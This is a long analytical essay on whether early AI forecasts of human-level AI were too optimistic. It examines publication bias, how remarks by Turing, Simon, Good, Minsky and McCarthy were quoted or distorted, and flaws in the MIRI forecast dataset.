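# Were early AI forecasts too optimistic? Publication bias and the historical record

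## The common view of past AI forecasts, and what would test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people. Since the field began in the 1950s, its researchers and many writers and businesspeople have predicted when we will have *human-level AI*, a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Such a prediction is a *timeline forecast*, whether it gives a single date, a range of dates or a probability by some date. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a 2008 forecast by Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s. The *distance* of a forecast is the number of years between when someone makes it and the date it names. Legg's forecast had a distance of about 17 years.

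The common view is that past AI forecasts were repeatedly much too early, so new ones should be discounted. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, writes that "Overconfident predictions about AI are as old as the field itself". She describes a cycle in which an apparent breakthrough brings bold forecasts and money, then progress stalls and the money goes away. In 2021 she expected the cycle to continue, and she listed Legg among the optimists of the day. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had encountered a simpler version of the argument, that people repeatedly over-hyped AI in the past, so current projections are probably too optimistic as well. He went back to the original sources to test it.

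In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used data to reach a version of the common view. They had 95 timeline forecasts, which researchers at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had gathered from the literature. Fifteen had already failed. When Armstrong and Sotala plotted how many years ahead each forecast placed AI, the failed forecasts looked much like the rest, and they concluded that recent forecasters could well be making the same errors as their predecessors. This inference is weaker than it looks, because "twenty years from now" can be wrong when someone says it in 1960 and right when someone says it in 2010. Their advice was also milder than the common view, since they wanted much more uncertainty around any date, which allows for AI to come sooner as well as later.

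Some versions of the view add that over-optimistic projections were one cause of the periods when funding dried up, now called "AI winters". Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, a history of how AI researchers of the 1970s debated their social responsibilities, notes that earlier writers made this claim. She finds the name "AI winters" simplistic.

The argument also has a political use. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece on the conservative American site Townhall, starts from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that radiology would cease to be a profession within five years, and ends by arguing against sweeping AI regulation. Hinton agrees that he was wrong, and one of his two explanations is that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans. But his forecast concerned the demand for one job,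 which has little bearing on when machines will match people in general. Lovely, in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovene version of an MIT Technology Review article, quotes two White House advisers who made similar arguments after OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed many users. David Sacks said that the doomsayers' forecasts had been wrong, and Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent general AI a harmful distraction.

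Recent evidence points to the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of progress. AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters" (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) all expected less progress than occurred. Those who were too optimistic were mostly AI company leaders, and only slightly. This suggests that readers who discount every AI forecast out of habit can lose accuracy, though an 18-month check doesn't show whether forecasts made in 1965 were too optimistic.

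### A short history of the field

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). McCarthy and his colleagues proposed that ten men study the subject for two months, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of its problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. They thought the major obstacle was people's inability to write the right programs, more than any lack of machine capacity. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the workshop, which ran for eight weeks at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956 and is widely regarded as the founding event of the field (UMBC, 2025).

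Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. He gathered from the histories he read that some, but not all, of the first researchers thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades. Nearly all the famous quotations about early AI come from these years.

Then money became harder to get. In 1966 a scientific panel gave American agencies such a damning report on machine translation that support for it largely ended. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill published a harsh survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. The same year, the US Congress barred ARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had been AI's largest funder, from funding work without a direct military purpose. Many accounts, including *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), place a first AI winter in the mid-1970s, after these critical reports.

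Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, thinks the first AI winter never happened. In his 2023 Communications of the ACM column, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, he reports that the main professional group for AI grew from 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out to 3,500 by mid-1978. He adds that Congress was acting on Vietnam-era worries about military influence over universities, and that the Research Council had commissioned Lighthill specifically to justify taking money away from one laboratory in Edinburgh. Haigh does agree with the common view of the forecasts, and says that the pioneers "consistently and spectacularly overestimated" their methods. So the forecasts may have been as bad as their reputation, but it is doubtful that the whole field shrank because of them.

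The 1980s brought a boom in *expert systems*, programs that apply hand-written rules based on specialists' knowledge. Haigh recounts the boom and its collapse in a companion column in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. The computer maker DEC boasted that two of these systems saved it more than $40 million a year. Japan launched its ambitious Fifth Generation computing project, and other governments, afraid of falling behind, spent heavily in response. At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale warned his colleagues that inflated expectations might end in an "AI Winter". The winter came by the end of the decade, partly because companies found that they needed new experts to maintain the systems meant to replace experts. The slump lasted about two decades, until researchers succeeded strikingly with deep learning, which trains large networks of simulated neurons on data.

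The bust of the late 1980s is poor evidence about timeline forecasts, although people often cite it as a second punishment for rash forecasts. Investors lost money on expert systems, and Muehlhauser judges that the excitement was mostly about narrow programs that companies could sell. Hardly anyone was publishing dates for human-level AI at the time, and only three of the individual forecasts he examined date from between 1971 and 1992.

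### Three questions in one

The common view runs together questions that need separate answers:

1. Were the forecasts wrong?
2. Were the forecasts on record typical of what researchers believed at the time?
3. Were the forecasts unreasonable on the evidence then available?

A forecast *falls due* when the date it named has passed, and it can then be checked. A 1970 forecast of human-level AI by 1985 fell due in 1985 and failed, while a 1970 forecast for 2070 won't fall due for decades. Until human-level AI exists, a forecast can be shown to be too early but not too late. A list of failed forecasts will therefore lean towards optimism even if the forecasters as a group did not. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, also points out that individual forecasts disagree so much that many must be off by decades, though together they may still be informative.

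It is hard to tell whether the recorded forecasts were typical, because most early researchers left no record of what they expected. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how fast the field would reach human-level AI. He thinks most early researchers may have been more sceptical than the famous optimists and may have had less reason to write about their views. The best check is a poll from the same period, and respondents to the earliest one he knew of, from 1972, were considerably more cautious than the famous optimists.

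Whether the optimists were unreasonable depends on the evidence they had, not on what happened next, since even a careless forecaster can turn out right. This is hard to judge in hindsight because people who know the outcome tend to feel that it was inevitable. Armstrong, Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh tried to judge the Dartmouth proposal this way in *AI prediction case study 1* (2013). They would have liked more humility in the text, but they found the plan well thought out and its authors as expert as anyone could then be, and they wrote that "rarely have such plausible predictions turned out to be so wrong."

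How much to discount a new forecast depends on whether the old forecasts were wrong, whether they were typical of their time, and whether they were careless. If they were wrong but unusual, the main lesson is about which remarks people remember, and there is little reason to distrust the ordinary researcher who makes a forecast today. If they were wrong, typical and careless, the discount is fair, at least until forecasters show better habits. If they were wrong and typical but careful, the evidence of the 1960s was too thin for anyone to forecast well, and the right discount depends on whether today's evidence is better.

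### From a belief to a statistic

Readers today know what people believed about AI in 1965 only indirectly, usually through a quotation or a number. Forecasts pass through six stages (belief, statement, publication, quotation, dataset, and statistic), and some are lost at every stage.

Suppose that in 1965 an optimist expects human-level AI in 15 years and a sceptic expects it in 80. The optimist gives the date in a talk, and a journalist prints it. The sceptic writes up a theorem-proving program without making a forecast, because a machine that might arrive in 2045 has no bearing on the work. Decades later, an author who wants an example of early hype repeats the optimist's date, perhaps from someone else's book and without its context. The choice of quotation can also change how a forecaster appears. Claude Shannon, one of the Dartmouth organisers, appears as an optimist in 1961 in Mitchell's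 account and as a sceptic that same year in Muehlhauser's, because they quote different remarks.

Next, someone building a dataset has to find the quotation, decide whether it counts as a forecast, and turn a phrase such as "within a generation" into a year. Even a careful compiler can record only one side of a disagreement. Ray Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test (roughly, pass for human in conversation) by 2029, and Mitch Kapor bet that none would. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* reports that the MIRI dataset listed Kurzweil as making a prediction and Kapor as making none.

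Last, an analyst summarises the dataset with a statistic, most often the *median*, or middle value. In the example from 1965, the sceptic never reached the dataset, and the median of the remaining forecasts is 1980. A single person's forecast also has a median, which is the year by which that person gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving.

The forecasts that follow this path are *public statements*, which people chose to make in a book, article, talk or interview, as the optimist did. A *survey* collects forecasts from people who all answered the same question. It avoids much of the path because dull opinions are counted like any others. AI Impacts (2024) describes a large survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, whose organisers questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. If the dates in a survey differ from those in public statements made in the same years, the difference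 is a clue to the path's effect.

In medicine or psychology, *publication bias* means that journals print striking results more readily than dull ones. If twenty teams test a useless drug, one of them may see an improvement by luck. If only that team publishes, doctors who read the journals will think the drug works, even though nobody lied. Forecasts are subject to publication bias when some are more likely than others to be stated, printed, quoted or recorded. For example, a magazine adds to the bias if it runs an interview that predicts thinking machines in eight years but turns down one that predicts them in eighty. AI Impacts expects the bias to favour early dates on the whole.

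Publication bias is a form of *selection bias*, which arises whenever someone studies a sample chosen in a way that is related to the thing being measured. Selection bias can occur before anyone makes a public forecast. People who expect a field to progress are more likely to join it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that a poll of AI researchers will therefore probably give earlier dates than the evidence warrants, even if every researcher answers honestly. The plainest case of selection bias is a website, The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), which has only two categories for its entries, falsified and still open. The site has no category for forecasts that came true, so a failure rate calculated from its closed entries will be 100%.

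## The famous forecasts of 1950 to 1972 and how they were quoted

The common view rests largely on remarks by four people: Alan Turing, Herbert Simon, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky. Muehlhauser traced early forecasts to the original books and talks, and often found that later versions differed. Some of the forecasts still look as bad as their reputation when checked against the originals, but others were conditional or concerned something much narrower than human-level AI. The most extreme one is a magazine quotation that Minsky denied.

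### Passing for human, and winning at chess

The oldest of these forecasts is also the most precise. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described an *imitation game*, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and then decides which is which. He believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play this game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. For the forecast to hold, a machine had to fool at least three interrogators in ten by about 2000.

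Machines met these terms some time between 2023 and 2025, judging by three experiments that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran at the University of California, San Diego. In the first, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7% of 855 games when it had the right instructions. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), it passed 54% of the time, and real people passed 67% of the time. Interrogators in the first two experiments talked to only one partner, which made the test easier for the machine than Turing's game, where they could compare it with a real person. Jones and Bergen restored that comparison in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). When they told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang, interrogators chose it over the real human in 73% of games. Without the persona it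 won 36%, still above Turing's 30%.

Turing's forecast therefore took about seventy-five years to come true instead of fifty. His threshold was also low. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, came close to it in the 2025 experiment, winning 27% of its games when the interrogators came from an online recruitment site. But the programs that passed the threshold were much larger than he expected. Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model that won 56% of its games with the same persona, has 405 billion parameters, which take up thousands of times as much storage as he allowed.

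Turing's 1950 predictions did not include a forecast of human-level AI. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He did predict that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, but that is a forecast about the use of words, and it is hard to score. He said he published his guesses because conjectures suggest useful lines of research.

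Later writers have made Turing's forecast simpler and stronger. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) mentions the 30% figure on its first page, but two pages later it gives "An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000" as an example of a dated forecast. The roboticist Rodney Brooks reverses the figure, saying Turing gave the machine a 70% chance of fooling a person. He also reads Turing as expecting a machine that could think as well as a human by 2000. This reading turns a forecast about five minutes of conversation, which came true late, into a failed forecast of when human-level AI would arrive.

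Herbert Simon, a social scientist and one of the founders of AI, gave the banquet address at an operations research conference in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had prepared it with his colleague Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and that one would also write music in that time that critics would accept as having considerable aesthetic value. In 1968 the strongest chess programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry on an anonymous website that scores AI forecasts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, forty years after the forecast.

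Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recalled that the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s explicitly believed that getting to the essence of great chess playing would mean getting to the core of human intellectual behaviour. Deep Blue refuted this by beating the best player in the world while being useless at almost everything else. Simon's failed chess forecast is therefore good evidence that he misjudged the pace of progress, but it was not a forecast of human-level AI, even if he might have thought that champion-level chess and human-level AI would arrive close together.

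Simon also talked about general intelligence in the same address. He said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date. Muehlhauser infers from the ten-year forecasts around this passage that Simon had the next few decades in mind, which seems fair. But *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a Conversable Economist blog post about the lecture, more or less applies the ten-year horizon of the chess forecast to the undated passage.

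At least one chess expert thought Simon was wrong at the time. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes his recollection that he had read about the program behind the forecast and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". He misremembers the occasion of the forecast, placing it in 1956 and calling it Simon's inaugural address as president of the society. The page records his doubts as an anecdote about Simon and doesn't say when he himself expected a computer to become champion.

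### Good's moving dates and Minsky's generation

I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, gave dates for human-level AI four times in eleven years. Muehlhauser found all four statements.

| Year | What Good forecast | Date | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979 (1972 to 1989) | 20 years (13 to 30) |
| 1962 | A machine at the level of "the baby Newton", then an explosion in science | 1978 | 16 years |
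| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", more probable than not | By the end of the century | Up to 35 years |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, plus or minus 10 | 24 years (14 to 34) |

Quoting only the 20 years from Good's 1959 forecast makes him sound much surer than he was. He guessed that the machine would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", but only if people built it within the next hundred years, which he called "odds on". If he meant 60% by "odds on", he gave the years from 1972 to 1989 a probability of at most 60% and put the other 40% on the machine being built after 2059 or never.

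By 1962 Good had dropped the condition. He reasoned that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, reaching a baby's intelligence would be mostly a matter of expense, and a baby Newton's would cost only a little more. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design a better one. He allowed that his cost estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, a range of about $50 million to $5 billion, but he gave a single year for the date.

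All four forecasts failed, including the last, whose range ended in 2004. Between 1959 and 1970, Good's central date moved about 15 years later, more than the 11 years that had passed. The comparison is a little rough because his target also changed. By 1965 he was forecasting a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is more than human-level AI. Even so, nobody had built a human-level machine by the forecast dates. Good deserves some credit for revising his estimate in print, which few of the other early forecasters did.

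Minsky published two forecasts that sound alike but differ greatly as evidence. In 1961, when he was 33, he said he was very optimistic and that "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." This had not happened when he died in 2016, but that doesn't refute the forecast, because he said only that it "may" happen.

In 1967 Minsky no longer hedged. He was "convinced" that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines, and that "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this should have happened between 1992 and 1997, when chess programs were catching up with the world champion but AI was otherwise in a slump. Minsky made the forecast in his own book, about the whole range of human intellect, and reading it in context does not make it milder. It is probably the best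 single quotation to support the common view that early AI forecasts were too optimistic.

### Simon's "any work that a man can do"

Simon also wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser calls this one of the most commonly quoted early AI forecasts. It comes from "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", an essay for a volume marking the tenth anniversary of a business school, in which Simon described what companies would look like in 1985.

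The sentence comes from a passage about which jobs people and machines would do. Simon expected the division to follow *comparative advantage*, under which work goes to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better in absolute terms. A machine might be ten times as productive as a person at bookkeeping but only twice as productive at driving an excavator. If machines are scarce, it then makes sense to use them for bookkeeping and leave the excavator to people. Simon thought people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in work on rough terrain, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some kinds of unstructured problem solving and face-to-face service. He expected people to be only "somewhat less involved" in the day-to-day work of organisations and somewhat more involved in maintaining the systems that did that work.

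As a forecast about jobs, this was rather good. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), the economist Richard Langlois judged that the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well". He contrasted them with Simon's better-known forecasts about AI and called the essay one of Simon's more obscure works. Yet one of the best-known AI forecasts comes from this essay, so the forecast apparently became famous without making the essay well known.

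Muehlhauser concludes from the context that it isn't clear Simon meant human-level AI. But the context is a weaker defense of the forecast than this suggests, because Simon made two separate claims, one beginning "Technologically" and the other "Economically". Comparative advantage belongs to the economic claim. It applies even when machines can do all jobs, so it doesn't weaken the technical claim that machines would be able to do them. In 1980 no machine could run a department, nurse a patient or write a decent essay at any price, so the forecast was wrong even if Simon meant a different special-purpose machine for each kind of work rather than a single machine with general intelligence. The passage does show that he didn't expect machines to push people out of work by 1980.

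AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* also shifts the date. It places the forecast in 1965, citing a book Simon published that year, which moves the due date from 1980 to 1985. The entry omits the comparative-advantage passage. The five-year shift doesn't affect whether Simon was right, but it would matter to anyone using the entry to compare optimism across decades.

### Minsky's "three to eight years"

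On 20 November 1970 the American magazine Life ran *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a feature by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach (1970) reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. According to Darrach, Minsky also said it would be at genius level a few months later. The three-to-eight-year forecast was for 1973 to 1978, and it is far more extreme than anything Minsky published himself.

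Minsky denied having said it. McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, two historians of AI whom Muehlhauser cites, report that he wrote a rebuttal after seeing the article. In an interview published in 1997, he said the quotation was "made up". Bert Raphael, a leader of the Shakey project, complained to McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Raphael said the team was changing computer systems throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him.

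If that is true, the opening of the article is fiction. Darrach describes following the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour, watching it look into one room after another, and getting gooseflesh as it fetched a ramp to reach a block on a platform. Crevier says that the real Shakey could barely navigate straight corridors. Darrach also wrote that the robot, with the right equipment, could travel about the moon for months and decide on its own to bridge crevices. Some of his mistakes can be spotted without inside knowledge, such as misspelling the robot's name throughout and calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

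Another detail in the article fits badly with the quotation. Darrach reported that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had begun a two-year "crash attack" on machine learning that autumn by trying to get a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told him it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb she didn't have it for lunch. It would be strange to plan two years on nursery rhymes while expecting a machine that could read Shakespeare in as little as three, though an optimist might have seen nursery rhymes as the way to Shakespeare.

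The defence has weaknesses too. Muehlhauser never found a copy of Minsky's rebuttal, so we can't check exactly what Minsky denied in 1970. He may have objected to every word, or only to a date he had offered as a best case. Minsky's surviving account is from 27 years later, when the forecast had long been an embarrassment. He said then that he had believed in "realism", as summed up in McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. The earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find of Minsky quoting that remark is from 1981, and the remark is hard to reconcile with Minsky's conviction in 1967 that a generation would be enough.

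Darrach also reported that he had checked the forecast with other AI researchers. Many called Minsky's timetable somewhat wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply. If this is accurate, a good part of the field expected human-level AI by about 1985, and it hardly matters whether Minsky said eight years or fifteen. But the replies are anonymous and come from the same reporter whose quotations the researchers disputed. If the Minsky quotation is rejected because Darrach was unreliable, the fifteen-year replies have to be rejected too. Using either one as evidence requires explaining why Raphael was wrong.

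Later retellings mostly omit these doubts. AGIRecord's *Marvin Minsky* presents the quotation as a failed forecast for 1978 and doesn't mention the denial. *This week in The History of AI*, a post on the site AIWS.net, repeats the quotation and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". Armstrong and colleagues appear to cite the Life article as an example of someone claiming that AI is just around the corner. Even Muehlhauser's transcription has a slip, giving "will be able to" where Life printed that the machine "will begin to educate itself". People also remember the article's optimists better than its sceptics, though Darrach wrote that many computer scientists considered talk of autonomous computers "a lot of cybernetic hoopla".

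### Five years or five hundred

Other early researchers were more careful, including Claude Shannon and the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) argued for a close partnership between people and computers. Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking "in the distant future", partly to avoid an argument with other enthusiasts for AI, but he was interested in the time before that. An Air Force study group had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. Licklider calculated that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added, "The 15 may be 10 or 500".

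Taken literally, his period of partnership could end at any time from 1975 to 2465. A compiler who wanted a single date from the paper would probably choose 1980. But that date came from the study group, not from him, and it concerned military problem solving, which is much narrower than all human work.

John McCarthy was cautious in almost the same way. On 21 April 1972 he wrote to Donald Michie, the British researcher who would publish that year's poll of computer scientists, about a conference they were both considering. McCarthy thought it was probably possible to write programs more intelligent than humans in every way. He said this might take five years or five hundred, because it depended on fundamental discoveries, and researchers had most likely not yet identified the fundamental problems.

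The earliest remark of this kind that Muehlhauser could find was from 1977, when McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and would take five to 500 years. The letter shows that McCarthy already held this view in 1972. This makes Minsky's account of his "realism" a little more believable, because the remark he remembered dates from no later than two years after the Life article. The letter doesn't show whether Minsky agreed with the remark in 1970.

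McCarthy took a similar line in a 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*. He was sure that machines would eventually be able to do any intellectual task humans can, but he wrote that no one understood intelligence well enough to define a programme with a substantial probability of producing it "in a specific time". He called progress in the theory "disappointingly slow" and compared the situation to genetics before the discovery of DNA's structure. He intended the memo to inform government funding of AI, especially ARPA's, so promising a date might have been useful to him.

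McCarthy may have been much more hopeful ten years before. According to a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy set up Stanford's AI project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years, an aim Moravec considered plausible for its time. This is a second-hand report from 25 years later, and Muehlhauser cites no document from 1963 to support it. But McCarthy himself recalled in 2006 that the Dartmouth workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because AI was harder than "we thought". Muehlhauser guesses that McCarthy started out about as optimistic as Simon and Minsky, and the letter to Michie doesn't contradict this. He probably changed his mind in the 1960s or very early 1970s. If so, he did it before the Lighthill report appeared in 1973, so he wasn't just making his forecasts more cautious to suit the critics.

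Anyone following the field in print would have had little chance of noticing the change of mind, because McCarthy's letter was private and the first published version that Muehlhauser found came five years later. McCarthy also earns little credit for accuracy, since a range that wide can't be shown to be too early until 2472. He was admitting that he didn't know, which was reasonable in 1972, but a later writer can't cite that as a prediction that came true.

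### Which forecasts were clearly too early

Minsky's 1967 statement and Good's series of dates are solid evidence for the common view that early AI forecasts were too optimistic. Simon's "any work" statement is too, when read as a claim about technology. His chess forecast also clearly failed, but it concerned only one game. Turing's forecast was about 25 years too early, and machines can pass his test without human-level AI.

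The Life quotation should carry little weight unless someone finds better evidence that Minsky said it. Moravec's report about McCarthy is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Simon gave no date for his "visible future", so it can't be said to have missed a deadline, and Minsky committed himself to very little in his 1961 remark.

The early optimists look less extreme once the doubtful items are left out. In the remaining forecasts, human-level AI is roughly 15 to 35 years away, compared with three to eight years in the Life quotation. These forecasts were still wrong by at least two decades, but they come from just three men, and Good made four of them.

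## How scattered forecasts were collected and turned into dates

Three men's forecasts are too few to show what forecasters in general expected. By 2012 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, had tried to collect every published AI prediction it could find. According to Stuart Armstrong's *AI timeline prediction data*, Luke Muehlhauser and the institute commissioned and paid for the work. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched for the predictions, Kaj Sotala sorted them into categories, and Armstrong turned them into dates. The resulting *MIRI dataset* supplied the 95 forecasts in Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper. They put the data online, and an outsider later used it to find a mistake behind one of the paper's main conclusions.

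### From 257 predictions to 95 dates

Wang and Potter found 257 predictions from between 1950 and 2012, but most give no date for human-level AI, and only 95 could be treated as timeline forecasts. In *AI timeline predictions*, the August 2012 blog post that first presented the data, Armstrong explains that he and his colleagues counted even philosophical arguments, such as that computers can't think because they have no bodies. He adds that people in the early days of computing were very willing to say that AI was impossible. Such claims can't be plotted by date, so the firmest sceptics were left out at this step, even when the searchers had found them.

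Armstrong and Sotala defined human-level AI as a machine capable of human-comparable cognitive performance. Very few of the 95 forecasters had named a year by which they gave such a machine a 50% chance. Armstrong therefore went through the list and reduced each entry to a single "median" date, using these rules:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
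- If the entry summarised the opinions of several experts, he took the date of the median expert.
- If the forecaster gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he took that date without adjusting it.

The midpoint rule works well for a forecast like Good's 1970 estimate of "c. 1994 ± 10", which becomes 1994. It works badly for very wide ranges. McCarthy's 1977 remark that AI would take five to 500 years would become a forecast for 2229, a date he had no particular reason to expect.

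The rule for groups discards most of the information in a poll. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have entered the 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists as one forecast. Good appears in the original list at least twice, so his forecasts had more weight than the whole poll.

Armstrong did not adjust the dates for partial and superintelligent AI because the list held few of either, in roughly equal numbers. The errors may roughly cancel in an average if they are of similar size, but any single date can still be far off. The definition of the target can shift a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, discusses a 2023 survey in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

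Some entries had no clear reading under any rule. Suppose that in 2000 one person says AI will arrive "in about 100 years" and another says "within 100 years". The first statement gives 2100. The second could be a range from 2000 to 2100, with its midpoint in 2050, or a deadline of 2100. The two speakers probably mean much the same thing, but using the midpoint would put their forecasts 50 years apart. Armstrong read extracts of the original texts to decide such cases, and he said that some of his choices were somewhat arbitrary. He also posted a copy of the data without his dates and encouraged other people to settle on their criteria first and then assign their own.

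### One forecast in three

Armstrong and Sotala drew two main conclusions from the dates, the first being that forecasters disagree widely. Forecasts were often fifty years apart, and seven named years after 2100. One of the longest-range forecasts was Armstrong's own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

The other conclusion was that forecasters tend to predict AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Of the 95 forecasts, 62 were by "experts" and 33 by "non-experts". AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%). A suspicious reader could say that forecasters favor this range because a machine 20 years away is close enough to make their work seem important, but far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong until late in their careers.

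Armstrong and Sotala called the experts' figure weak evidence for this theory, and the origin of the 15-to-25-year range makes it weaker still. In the August blog post, Armstrong had set out to test a different stereotype, that new technologies are always 20 to 30 years away. The data didn't quite fit, and he remarked that 15 to 25 years would fit better. The paper then presented that range as the theory to be tested. Any list of 95 numbers has some decade that is more crowded than the rest, and a theory chosen to match that decade will always pass a test on the same list. In this dataset, 34 of the 95 forecasts did fall within the range, but that is poor evidence of a general habit among forecasters.

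The paper also argued that expertise adds nothing to a timeline forecast, since the graphs for experts and non-experts looked almost identical. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the finding in 2014 and measured the spread of the dates. Excluding dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

### The column that didn't mean "expert"

Two years later, Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that the comparison had never been between experts and non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the public spreadsheet has no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It has eight columns for how people arrived at their forecasts, such as by a causal model or a philosophical argument. One of these columns is labelled "expert authority" and marks 62 forecasts, the same number as the paper's experts.

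The "expert" label seems to have covered forecasts by experts who relied on intuition and gave no further reasons, and forecasts by non-experts who relied on what experts said. Experts who argued from a model did not get the label, so the paper put many specialists among the non-experts. Grace's examples include Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, who both work on AI. Brad Darrach, the Life reporter who quoted Minsky's "three to eight years", was classed as an expert. Good, Brooks, Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Hans Moravec were each classed as both, because they had argued differently in different forecasts in the dataset.

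Grace estimated that only about ten of the 95 entries were obviously misclassified, and repeated entries for the same people made up a little over 10% of the data. The "expert" label was therefore related to real expertise, but too loosely for us to learn much about experts from the result. The paper had actually compared forecasts that rested on expert authority with forecasts that rested on something else. The two groups looked alike, which is unsurprising if people settle on a date first and only sometimes mention their reasons.

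Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title as Grace's, accepted the correction and blamed a communication error. He had coded the data in one way and it had been read in another. He thought that the paper's overall conclusion, that AI experts are not good at predicting timelines, still had three other supports:

1. **Expert forecasts disagree widely.** This is the best of the three, because if dates lie fifty years apart, many of them must be far off, whoever made them.
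2. **Many past forecasts have failed.** This has less force, because only forecasts that were too early can have failed so far.
3. **Psychologists have found that expertise needs certain conditions.** People become good judges when they face similar problems again and again and quickly learn whether they were right. Nobody gets that kind of practice at predicting a machine that has never existed. This is a reason to expect poor forecasts, though it doesn't measure how poor they are.

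Nobody at AI Impacts had time to classify all the forecasters properly and repeat the test, so Armstrong made a new comparison for Grace's post, using four groups that AI Impacts had already sorted people into. AI Impacts separated "AGI researchers", who work on artificial general intelligence (AI with a broad range of abilities), from other AI researchers.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
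|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

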